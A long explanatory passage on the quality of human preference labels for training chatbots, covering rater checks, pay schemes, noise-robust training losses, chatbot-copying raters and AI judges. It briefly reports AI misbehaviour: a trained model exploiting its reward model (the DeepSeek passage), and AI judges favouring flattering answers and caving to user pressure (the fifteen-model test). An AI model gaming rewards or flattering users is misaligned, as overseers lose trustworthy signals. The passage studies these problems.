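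Between these extremes, a rater may choose quickly because the pair was easy or because they didn't read the answers. A pair might be easy if, for example, one answer refused a reasonable request in its first line. A developer would want to trust the label more when the pair was easy than when the rater didn't read the answers.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tests an optimistic reading of fast choices, that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. The method sorts comparisons by speed, separately for each rater because some people are quicker than others, and trains the reward model to give larger margins to the faster choices. In simulations with invented response times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83 percent of the data.

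Response time did not help on real language data. The researchers used MultiPref, whose labels came from 227 crowdworkers, and repeated the training with 30 different splits of the data. Agreement among the four raters of each pair was a much better sign of a strong preference, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Using raters' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

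Kaufmann and colleagues suspect MultiPref's extra questions are the cause. Raters also had to judge separate qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than choosing. Careless, fast answers could also have weakened the signal, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Timing raters on difficult gold pairs could separate quick readers from guessers. If a rater's fast answers are as accurate as their slow ones, they are probably a quick reader. If the fast answers are close to 50 percent accurate, they are probably guessing.

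What raters click may be more informative than how long they take. In Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, six trained raters at Google ranked summaries in an interface that recorded when they changed their minds. How often raters changed their top choice was statistically related to how well they agreed. Hesitation is therefore a plausible sign of a hard decision, though six people are a small sample.

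### Agreement and written reasons

Comparing a rater with colleagues catches people who click at random, as long as most of the others are careful. But it can make careful raters look worse than careless ones when the carelessness follows a pattern. In the earlier example, where 30 percent of raters always choose the longer answer, a careful rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 63 percent of the time, while a length-follower agrees 65 percent of the time. Length-followers in this example have the higher agreement rate once they make up more than about 26 percent of the workforce. A manager who dismissed the raters with the lowest agreement would mostly dismiss careful ones.

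Reviewers can inspect the reasons raters write for their choices. A reason that cites a particular mistake is fairly good evidence that the rater read the answers, while general praise could apply to almost any pair. Asking Marek which balance each answer used to calculate interest would have tested him better than asking why he chose A.

People can also give reasons for a choice they never made, as some did in Wu's choice-blindness experiment. A rater could also have a chatbot write the reason.

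When Gooding and colleagues asked for feedback on a tool for highlighting words, all six raters said it was useful, but one had never highlighted anything. The researchers suggest that raters may feel they have to praise a new interface to keep their jobs. It is therefore worth recording what raters do on the screen as well as what they write.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates without an answer key. Their example used anesthetists who had judged the same patients' fitness for surgery. For a set of pairs with several labels each, a simple version works like this:

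1. Treat the majority choice on each pair as a provisional right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their labels with those answers.
3. Count the votes again, giving accurate raters more weight, and update the probability that each answer is right.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

If a rater's accuracy is a, the proper weight for their vote is ln(a / (1 − a)). The weight is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90 percent of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60 percent of the time, so the first outvotes five of the second. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. Below 50 percent accuracy the weight is negative, so reversing the labels of the contractor who sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose would make them useful, at least for the periods of sabotage.

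The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose three of the five people judging every pair always choose the longer answer. They form the majority each time, so the method treats them as always right. If length is unrelated to quality, the two careful raters match them about half the time and end up with almost no weight. Adding gold pairs, where the better answer is already known, would help only if the better answer is the shorter one in some of those pairs.

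It also needs several labels per pair. With only one label, each rater is the whole majority and appears perfect. A variant called Crowd-BT, which Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, relate to their own method, combines one reliability weight per rater with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(recorded choice) = w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability for the recorded choice and w is the rater's weight. A reward model can estimate p from other people's labels on similar pairs, so raters don't all have to judge the same pairs. Raters who choose by length remain a problem, because the reward model will have learned from their labels too.

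### Paying for checked work

*How Humans Help LLMs* also asks how a company should turn these checks into pay. The company moves first and announces how pay will depend on n checks. The rater then chooses η, the share of comparisons to treat carefully. The company never observes that choice, only how many checks the rater passes. Their payoffs are

rater: G(pay) − E(η)

company: V(η) − pay

G is the value of money to the rater, who dislikes risk and would take a guaranteed $200 over a gamble worth $200 on average. E is the burden of effort on the rater, which increases with η, and V is the value of the labels to the company. The rater accepts the job only if it is at least as good as the alternatives.

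If the company could observe η, it could pay a fixed sum for the right amount of care. Since it can't, pay has to depend partly on luck, and raters need extra money to accept the risk. The main result is the rate at which this loss shrinks as the company runs more checks.

A bonus scheme pays the rater a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing at least k of the n checks. The company's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n · log n). Under a linear scheme, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other scheme can shrink it at a faster rate. Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the loss to a quarter of its original size under linear pay, but only to about 44 percent under a bonus.

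The gold-question table shows why a bonus is less efficient. Improving from 70 to 80 percent accuracy raises the chance of passing by 30 points, but improving from 80 to 90 percent raises it by only about 8. Raters therefore have little reason to do much better than the pass mark, and with more checks they can safely aim closer to it. Liu and colleagues, including all four researchers behind the payment model, later extended the bonus result to a wider range of checks.

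When a check is worse at telling careful raters from guessers, pay based on it depends more on luck. At the earlier rates of eight minutes for a careful judgment, two for skimming and $15 an hour, 100 comparisons take $200 worth of time if done carefully and $50 if skimmed. Pay that rises linearly with the pass rate must therefore give careful raters at least $150 more on average. If an expert does the checking and careful raters pass 68 percent of the time against 50 percent for guessers, each percentage point must be worth at least $8.33. With 20 checks, a careful rater paid $200 on average would face a standard deviation of $87 from luck alone. If the checks were instead repeated items that careful raters pass 99 percent of the time, the standard deviation would be about $7.

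A scheme that pays for consistency gives the maximum to raters who always choose by length, even though they hardly read the responses. The payment model doesn't account for this because it assumes that careless raters choose at random.

Real contracts break several other assumptions:

- The rater understands how checks affect pay. Few respondents to the union survey found the standards for keeping their job completely clear.
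- The rater can choose any level of care. A strict time limit may make careful reading impossible, and more effort won't help someone who lacks the knowledge.
- Care is equally likely on every comparison. Fatigue and hard questions both make that doubtful.
- The company knows enough about the rater's costs and alternatives to predict the response to each offer.
- The company deals directly with the rater. In practice, a contracting firm often stands between them and may keep the gain from better labels.

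The model's conclusions rest on proofs and simulations, not on a trial with paid raters. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Harris in which bonuses tied to gold questions made crowdworkers more accurate. Their own Prolific experiment compares types of question, so it doesn't show how much a bonus improves the labels. They also mention a scheme by Shah and Zhou that encourages workers to skip questions they aren't confident about. That would suit Priya, who currently has to pick an answer even when she isn't confident.

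### Training losses that expect errors

Some developers leave the labels as they are and change the training loss instead. Most of this work concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, discuss two losses that assume the same error rate, ε, for every pair. Let L be the ordinary loss for the recorded label and L_rev the loss if the label were reversed:

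conservative loss = (1 − ε) · L + ε · L_rev

robust loss = ((1 − ε) · L − ε · L_rev) / (1 − 2ε)

The conservative loss limits the model's confidence in any label. With an ε of 10 percent, the ideal prediction for a pair never goes above 90 percent. The robust loss subtracts the expected contribution of the wrong labels, so if each label has a chance ε of being reversed, its average equals the loss on correct labels.

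That correction becomes unstable as errors approach half of all labels. At an error rate of 20 percent, the robust loss multiplies L by 1.33 and L_rev by −0.33. At 45 percent, the factors are 5.5 and −4.5, so small random variations in the data have a large effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real error rates between 5 and 20 percent, but *How Humans Help LLMs* cites work that found rates above 20 percent in many datasets.

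A single error rate for all pairs is unrealistic if raters make more mistakes on hard pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate error rate for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable their text is, and the model's reward margin. The length features are the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between their lengths, so they don't record which answer is longer. From these features, the method can learn that raters make more mistakes on long answers, but not that those mistakes favor the longer answer in a pair.

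Luo and colleagues go further and give each label its own reliability weight. Every label is trusted at first, but training then reduces the weight of labels that the model strongly contradicts, and can even reverse those labels. The method assumes that most labels are right and that the model has learned roughly the right preferences from them.

They tested their method by reversing some of the labels in 19,852 comparisons and training a small language model on them. The table shows how often this model's answers beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, so 50 percent means the two models are equally good.

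| Training loss | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The conservative loss did worse than no correction, even though the researchers set it to use the true error rate. Reliability weights did very well, as did a competing method that also treats each pair separately. Some of the benefit was unrelated to the reversed labels, because the weights also won 52.8 percent of the time when the researchers reversed no labels. A reward model judged the answers, so the results don't show what people would have preferred.

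The method was also fairly bad at finding reversed labels. It reduced the weight of only about 30 percent of them, and of 11 to 13 percent of the untouched labels. When careful raters split 80 to 20 on a pair, a single label can't reliably show whether someone reversed it. Luo and colleagues prove that, if a reversal is as likely as not, even someone who knew the true margin for such a pair would be wrong 20 percent of the time about whether the label was reversed.

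The reversals in that experiment were random. In separate simulations, Luo and colleagues also tied reversals to an irrelevant feature, which is closer to raters sharing a preference for longer answers. Their method removed about half of the estimation error that random reversals added relative to training on perfect labels, but only a little over a quarter of the error added by reversals that followed the feature.

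Shared shortcuts could even make the correction work against careful raters. If enough people pick the longer answer, the model learns to predict that longer answers win and then flags labels that favor a better, shorter answer as suspicious. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that errors linked to a feature can bias the starting model in the wrong direction, and their guarantees don't cover that case.

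### Whom a filter removes

Any filter will remove some careful people. Suppose 10 percent of raters guess and the other 90 percent are careful and answer 80 percent of questions correctly. The 20-question gold test removes nearly all the guessers, but careful raters so outnumber them that they still make up about 45 percent of those who fail. With 40 questions, that share falls to 28 percent. Giving people a second test before dismissing them would be fairer, and it would probably be cheaper than hiring replacements.

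Filtering by agreement also exaggerates the majority's preference when raters differ in their values or tastes. Say 75 percent of careful raters prefer one answer and 25 percent prefer the other, which gives a Bradley-Terry margin of 1.10. If a filter removes half of the minority, the split among the remaining raters becomes 86 to 14 and the margin grows to 1.79. The reward model then learns a much stronger preference, even though no rater has changed their mind.

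Coyne notes that Anthropic's 2022 team banned only a few workers whose data was very poor and did not select workers by agreement. This protects minority views but lets more careless labels through.

Filtering by consistency isn't neutral either, since it changed harm verdicts in PluriHarms. Companies probably can't avoid inconsistent ratings by hiring a different kind of person. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the difference in how inconsistent raters were.

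Combining checks makes it easier to tell honest raters with minority views from careless ones. Tom, who preferred the repayment plan for its table, might also disagree with most of his colleagues on other pairs. But he should do well on gold questions about facts, make the same choice when he sees a pair again, and give reasons that mention what is in the answers. Someone who guesses would do badly on the gold questions and the repeated pairs.

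### Breaks, shorter shifts and higher pay

All these checks look for bad labels after raters have submitted them. Changing the working conditions might prevent some bad labels, but there is much less evidence for this. The best evidence comes from the TOEFL scoring experiment, in which raters with shorter shifts or sessions were somewhat more accurate. No comparable trial of breaks or shorter shifts seems to exist for people who compare chatbot answers.

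Evidence on pay is just as thin. Gooding and colleagues paid their six raters by the day, regardless of output, to encourage careful work. They paid everyone the same way, so the study can't show whether daily pay helped. Average agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.59 in the old interface and 0.46 in the new one, under the same pay arrangement. The new task was harder, and the raters had six months' practice with the old one.

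Better working conditions could be worth paying for if they make raters more careful. As a rough estimate, if careless raters guess at random, the number of labels needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to 1/η², where η is the share of careful judgments. Raising that share from 70 to 90 percent would cut the number of labels by about 40 percent, so a company could pay up to 65 percent more per label without spending more overall. A paid 15-minute break after every two hours of work adds about 12.5 percent to labor costs, but total spending would not rise if the breaks increased the share of careful judgments from 70 to about 74 percent.

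If careless raters follow length instead, the calculation understates the benefit of better conditions, because extra labels are no substitute for them.

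## When an AI does or assists the judging

A bored rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice instead of skimming them. AI companies forbid this, but some have also built AI assistants for raters or let a model do much of the judging.

### Raters who secretly use a chatbot

In September 2026, Cox interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One had used it, and shared what looked like a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor felt no joy in the job and had wanted "a little boost," so tedium may have motivated the AI use as much as money did.

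Contractors who review other people's work work under written rules for catching AI use. They may not use AI tools, including Grammarly and translation programs. They also may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, because these are unreliable. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and must weigh the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue.

Most of these clues are in written comments. If a rater copies a chatbot's choice but writes the comment themselves, the only clue left is how fast they worked, and they can hide that by waiting. The clues can also make honest raters look suspicious, since someone who has written 80 comments in a day may well start repeating the same words.

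### How common it is

No published estimate of chatbot use appears to cover preference raters. The available figures come from writing tasks and surveys, where a chatbot saves more effort than it does on a rating that takes a single click.

The best-known estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023). Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract, and trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human-written ones from an earlier study. Of the 46 new summaries, the classifier flagged 15 as ChatGPT's at a strict threshold and 21 at a looser one, the often-quoted range of 33 to 46 percent. Allowing for sampling error in so few summaries widens the range to 20 to 61 percent.

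*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* repeated the task on Prolific a few weeks later and estimated that about a third of 161 workers had used AI. A second experiment, with 720 workers, tested ways to discourage it. Asking people directly not to use a chatbot, and showing the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimated rate from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. A vaguer request to use their own words made little difference. Of the 31 workers whom the most reliable signs identified as having used AI, only 11 admitted it when asked afterward.

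Later figures vary with what researchers count:

- Stanford GSB describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users, nearly a third of whom said they had used AI in some of their survey work. A person who did so once counts the same as one who always does.
- *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9 percent submitted text that they probably hadn't typed themselves.
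- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study of surveys that chatbots complete entirely. The study found a serious problem only on Mechanical Turk, where chatbots appeared to have completed 16 percent. Its lead author works for Prolific, a competitor, and the study also tested Prolific's own detection tool.

The methods differ too much for these numbers to establish a trend. In the keystroke study, the flagged participants did better than the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a manager looking for poor work would have missed them.

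Researchers who collect written answers mostly rely on the same clues as OpenAI's reviewers to detect AI use. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected such answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed AI use, most often from the writing style or unusually fast work. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

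A trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) could help explain why people use AI on paid tasks. Its researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 participants, randomly vary their base pay and bonuses, and ask about their AI use on tasks that include data labeling.

### What the developer receives

A copied label may well be correct. Suppose, as before, that careful raters pick the better answer 80 percent of the time and make mistakes independently. A chatbot picks it 90 percent of the time and always gives the same verdict on the same pair. A rater who copies the chatbot then looks better than a careful colleague on every check from the previous section:

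| Check | Careful rater | Rater who copies the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the 20-question gold test | 91% | 99.8% |
| Agrees with a careful colleague | 68% | 74% |
| Makes the same choice on a repeated pair | 68% | 100% |

If 30 percent of raters copy a chatbot's labels, the share of correct labels rises from 80 to 83 percent. A developer who only wants correct labels might welcome this, but would still be paying human wages for work a chatbot does almost for free.

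The chatbot gets a tenth of the pairs wrong, and everyone who copies it makes the same mistakes. Copying therefore does the same damage on those pairs as choosing the longer answer when the shorter one is better. The reward model learns the chatbot's biases as if they were human preferences.

Accuracy also doesn't help if the developer wants to know what people prefer. A chatbot's guess about which answer people in debt would rather receive isn't evidence of their preference, even when the guess is right. In the summary experiments, the AI-written texts kept more of the important keywords than the human-written ones, but they were much more similar to each other. Labels copied from a chatbot could similarly lose variety, although those experiments didn't test labels.

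### Finding copied labels

A label contains no prose to inspect. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical check instead. The company first gets a chatbot's verdict on each pair. It then takes all the pairs for which the chatbot chose, say, answer A, and calculates for each rater

score = agreement with colleagues on the same pair − agreement across different pairs

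Within this group, raters who copy the chatbot always choose A. Their labels match a colleague's equally often whether the two judged the same pair or different ones, so their score is zero. Careful raters notice things the chatbot missed. In the example above, two careful raters agree on 68 percent of the pairs they both judge, and their labels on different pairs match about 62 percent of the time, so their score is about 6 points. This gap is small, so the check needs many labels per rater, as well as several raters per pair.

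Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons, each with four human labels. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured how often each method ranked an original rater above a cheater, where chance would be 50 percent.

| Method | Average | Lowest tenth of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 65% | 40% or less |
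| Dawid and Skene's method | 68% | 41% or less |
| Agreement given the chatbot's verdict | 85% | 77% or less |

The two older methods sometimes ranked the cheaters above the honest raters. Before any correction, GPT-4's labels had a closer statistical link to human labels than two experts' labels had to each other. Both results fit the worked example.

The method works best when the company uses the same model as the cheaters, which is hard to ensure when raters can choose from dozens of models. It is also less likely to catch a rater who reads the answers first and consults a chatbot only when unsure, but that rater has done some of the work and is a less serious problem than one who copies everything.

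### Assistants that point out errors

An AI can also help raters openly. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). When the code contained mistakes that a model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the trained model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The trained model also found more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

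The critic then found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless," mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. Raters could have missed these errors through haste or a lack of expertise, and the number of errors alone doesn't show how often they missed them.

The critic sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead a rater into rejecting good code. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms. To do that, they had to check each alarm against the code, which a tired rater is tempted to skip.

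How the assistant presents its help also matters. In 2025, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in model answers. People relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence. For Ines, who missed the interest in the credit card example, highlighting the second row of the table might help more than telling her that B is correct.

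Splitting the task into small questions also helps. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole novels by having people judge summaries of short passages, and then summaries of those summaries, so they didn't need to read the book each time. A rater in the credit card example could answer "Does the balance in row two include interest?" in a few seconds, and even Marek might check. But somebody has to think of that question, and some faults, such as a contradiction between the first page and the last, can't be seen by reading any one piece alone.

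### When the advice is wrong

Even trained professionals can defer to bad advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 percent to less than 50 percent. Reading mammograms differs from comparing chatbot answers, but raters have less training than radiologists and usually less at stake.

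Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. If q is that share, the rater's accuracy is

q · (accuracy with right advice) + (1 − q) · (accuracy with wrong advice)

Suppose a rater is right 75 percent of the time alone, 95 percent with right advice and 40 percent with wrong advice. An assistant that is right 60 percent of the time lowers the rater's accuracy to 73 percent. Accuracy improves only if the assistant is right more than about 64 percent of the time, and it reaches 89.5 percent with an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time.

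That is a large improvement, but still slightly worse than the assistant alone. A rater who accepted every recommendation would be right 90 percent of the time, so a company that looks only at accuracy could reward raters for not checking and end up with the same copied labels it dismisses contractors for submitting. To guard against this, the company could hide the advice until the rater has made a first choice, or occasionally plant wrong advice and count who follows it.

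### AI judges in place of raters

Some developers have removed people from most of the comparisons. In 2022, Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against written principles. The model's choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In 2024, OpenAI described rewards based on a model's answers to small yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether a refusal sounds judgmental. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported training its R1-Zero model with automatic checks of mathematical answers and computer programs. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because the model being trained might learn to exploit it.

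Those descriptions cover older models and don't show how much human judging remains behind the current ones. The evidence from workers is mixed. According to a 2025 Wired report quoted by Slashdot, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a system that would replace them by automatically rating answers for Google. But according to a document that Cox obtained in 2026, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

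An AI judge doesn't tire, and if it handles each comparison separately, its judgments don't get worse as it makes more of them. But its weaknesses are constant too. If a single AI judge is biased toward long answers, that bias affects every comparison, whereas in a human workforce, raters who ignore length dilute the effect of those who favor it.

AI judges also have some biases that people largely lack. The AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment picked the flattering answer far more often than people did. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time after they swapped the order of two answers, though the answers were deliberately similar and GPT-4 is now a very old model. For comparison, the human raters in *PARIKSHA* kept their verdicts more than 90 percent of the time.

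Position bias is the easiest of these to fix. A developer can run every comparison in both orders and discard the verdicts that change, which doubles the computation but needs no human labor. As with human raters, swapping the order does not correct a preference for length or flattery.

### Fifteen models under pressure

Wu gave fifteen AI judges a version of the choice-blindness test. In the human test, most people had failed to notice when the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The AI judges came from eight companies and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each judge chose one answer from each of 200 pairs in Anthropic's dataset and gave a reason. Wu then sent a second message and recorded whether the judge went along with it.

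| Second message | How often the judges went along with it |
|---|---|
| A calm but false statement that the judge had preferred the other answer | At most 1.5% for nine models, and 4% to 33% for the other six |
| A true statement of its choice, with the opinion that the other answer was much better and a request to reconsider | 91.4% for the median model |

The second result covers thirteen models, because a coding error had mixed the two conditions for the other two.

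Most of the judges therefore did far better than people at noticing a false account of their choice. However, the comparison favors the judges, because their earlier verdict and reasons were still in the text they were processing, while the human participants had to rely on memory. When Wu had the judges first give only their choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models almost never accepted the false account in either version.

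The result under pressure is more worrying, with some caveats. On a question of taste, a model that changes its verdict to match a person's stated preference isn't necessarily making a mistake. Newer models may also change their verdicts less often under pressure than these did. And nobody argues with an AI judge during ordinary training, because software collects each verdict only once. The result matters more for people who check an AI judge by questioning its verdicts. If a reviewer writes that the other answer seems better and the judge agrees, the reviewer has learned almost nothing about which answer is better.

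### Writing the criteria

Automatic tests and AI judges still depend on people to decide what counts as a good answer. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them," 2026) reports that this work has grown because no software can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed standards for good work in their fields.

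The feature follows Katya, a former journalist and marketing writer who found work through Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample user requests, an ideal answer to each, and a long checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good.

That may cure low-effort judging for some people, but her project stopped two days after she started and never resumed. Her next offer, to rate chatbot conversations, arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid of losing this job as suddenly as the last, she worked until she couldn't stay awake. One person's experience can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the same workers may move between writing criteria and rating answers, and still be exhausted from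 one job when they start the other.

A careless checklist can do more damage than a careless label. If a developer uses a prompt ten times in training and the policy writes 64 answers each time, a single checklist determines the scores of 640 answers. If Ines writes the checklist for the credit card question in her sixth hour and includes the incorrect criterion "gives 22 months as the repayment time," every correct answer loses points. If Marek includes "presents the figures in a table," the policy learns to produce tables. An AI judge that applies these criteria perfectly will make the damage worse. Still, a checklist is easier to inspect than a label, and a second expert who reads it could catch either mistake before training begins.

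### Checking the judge

Developers also need people to test an AI judge. They usually compare its verdicts with human labels, which works only if the raters are careful. Suppose one AI judge picks the better answer 90 percent of the time and another always picks the longer answer. As before, careful raters are right 80 percent of the time, and length is unrelated to quality.

| People who check the judge | Match with the good judge | Match with the length judge |
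|---|---|---|
| All careful | 74% | 50% |
| 30% click at random | 67% | 50% |
| 30% choose the longer answer | 67% | 65% |

Checkers who click at random make the good judge look worse, but it still scores clearly higher than a judge that only counts words. When 30 percent of the checkers pick the longer answer instead, that gap almost disappears, and a developer could easily choose the word-counting judge.

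The *HumanAgencyBench* review suggested that human labels aren't automatically a better standard than an AI judge's. A developer would learn more by having experts work slowly through a few hundred pairs on which people and the AI judge disagree, including many in which the longer answer is worse. This requires far fewer judgments than labeling a whole training set, so the developer can afford to pay for the time each one takes.
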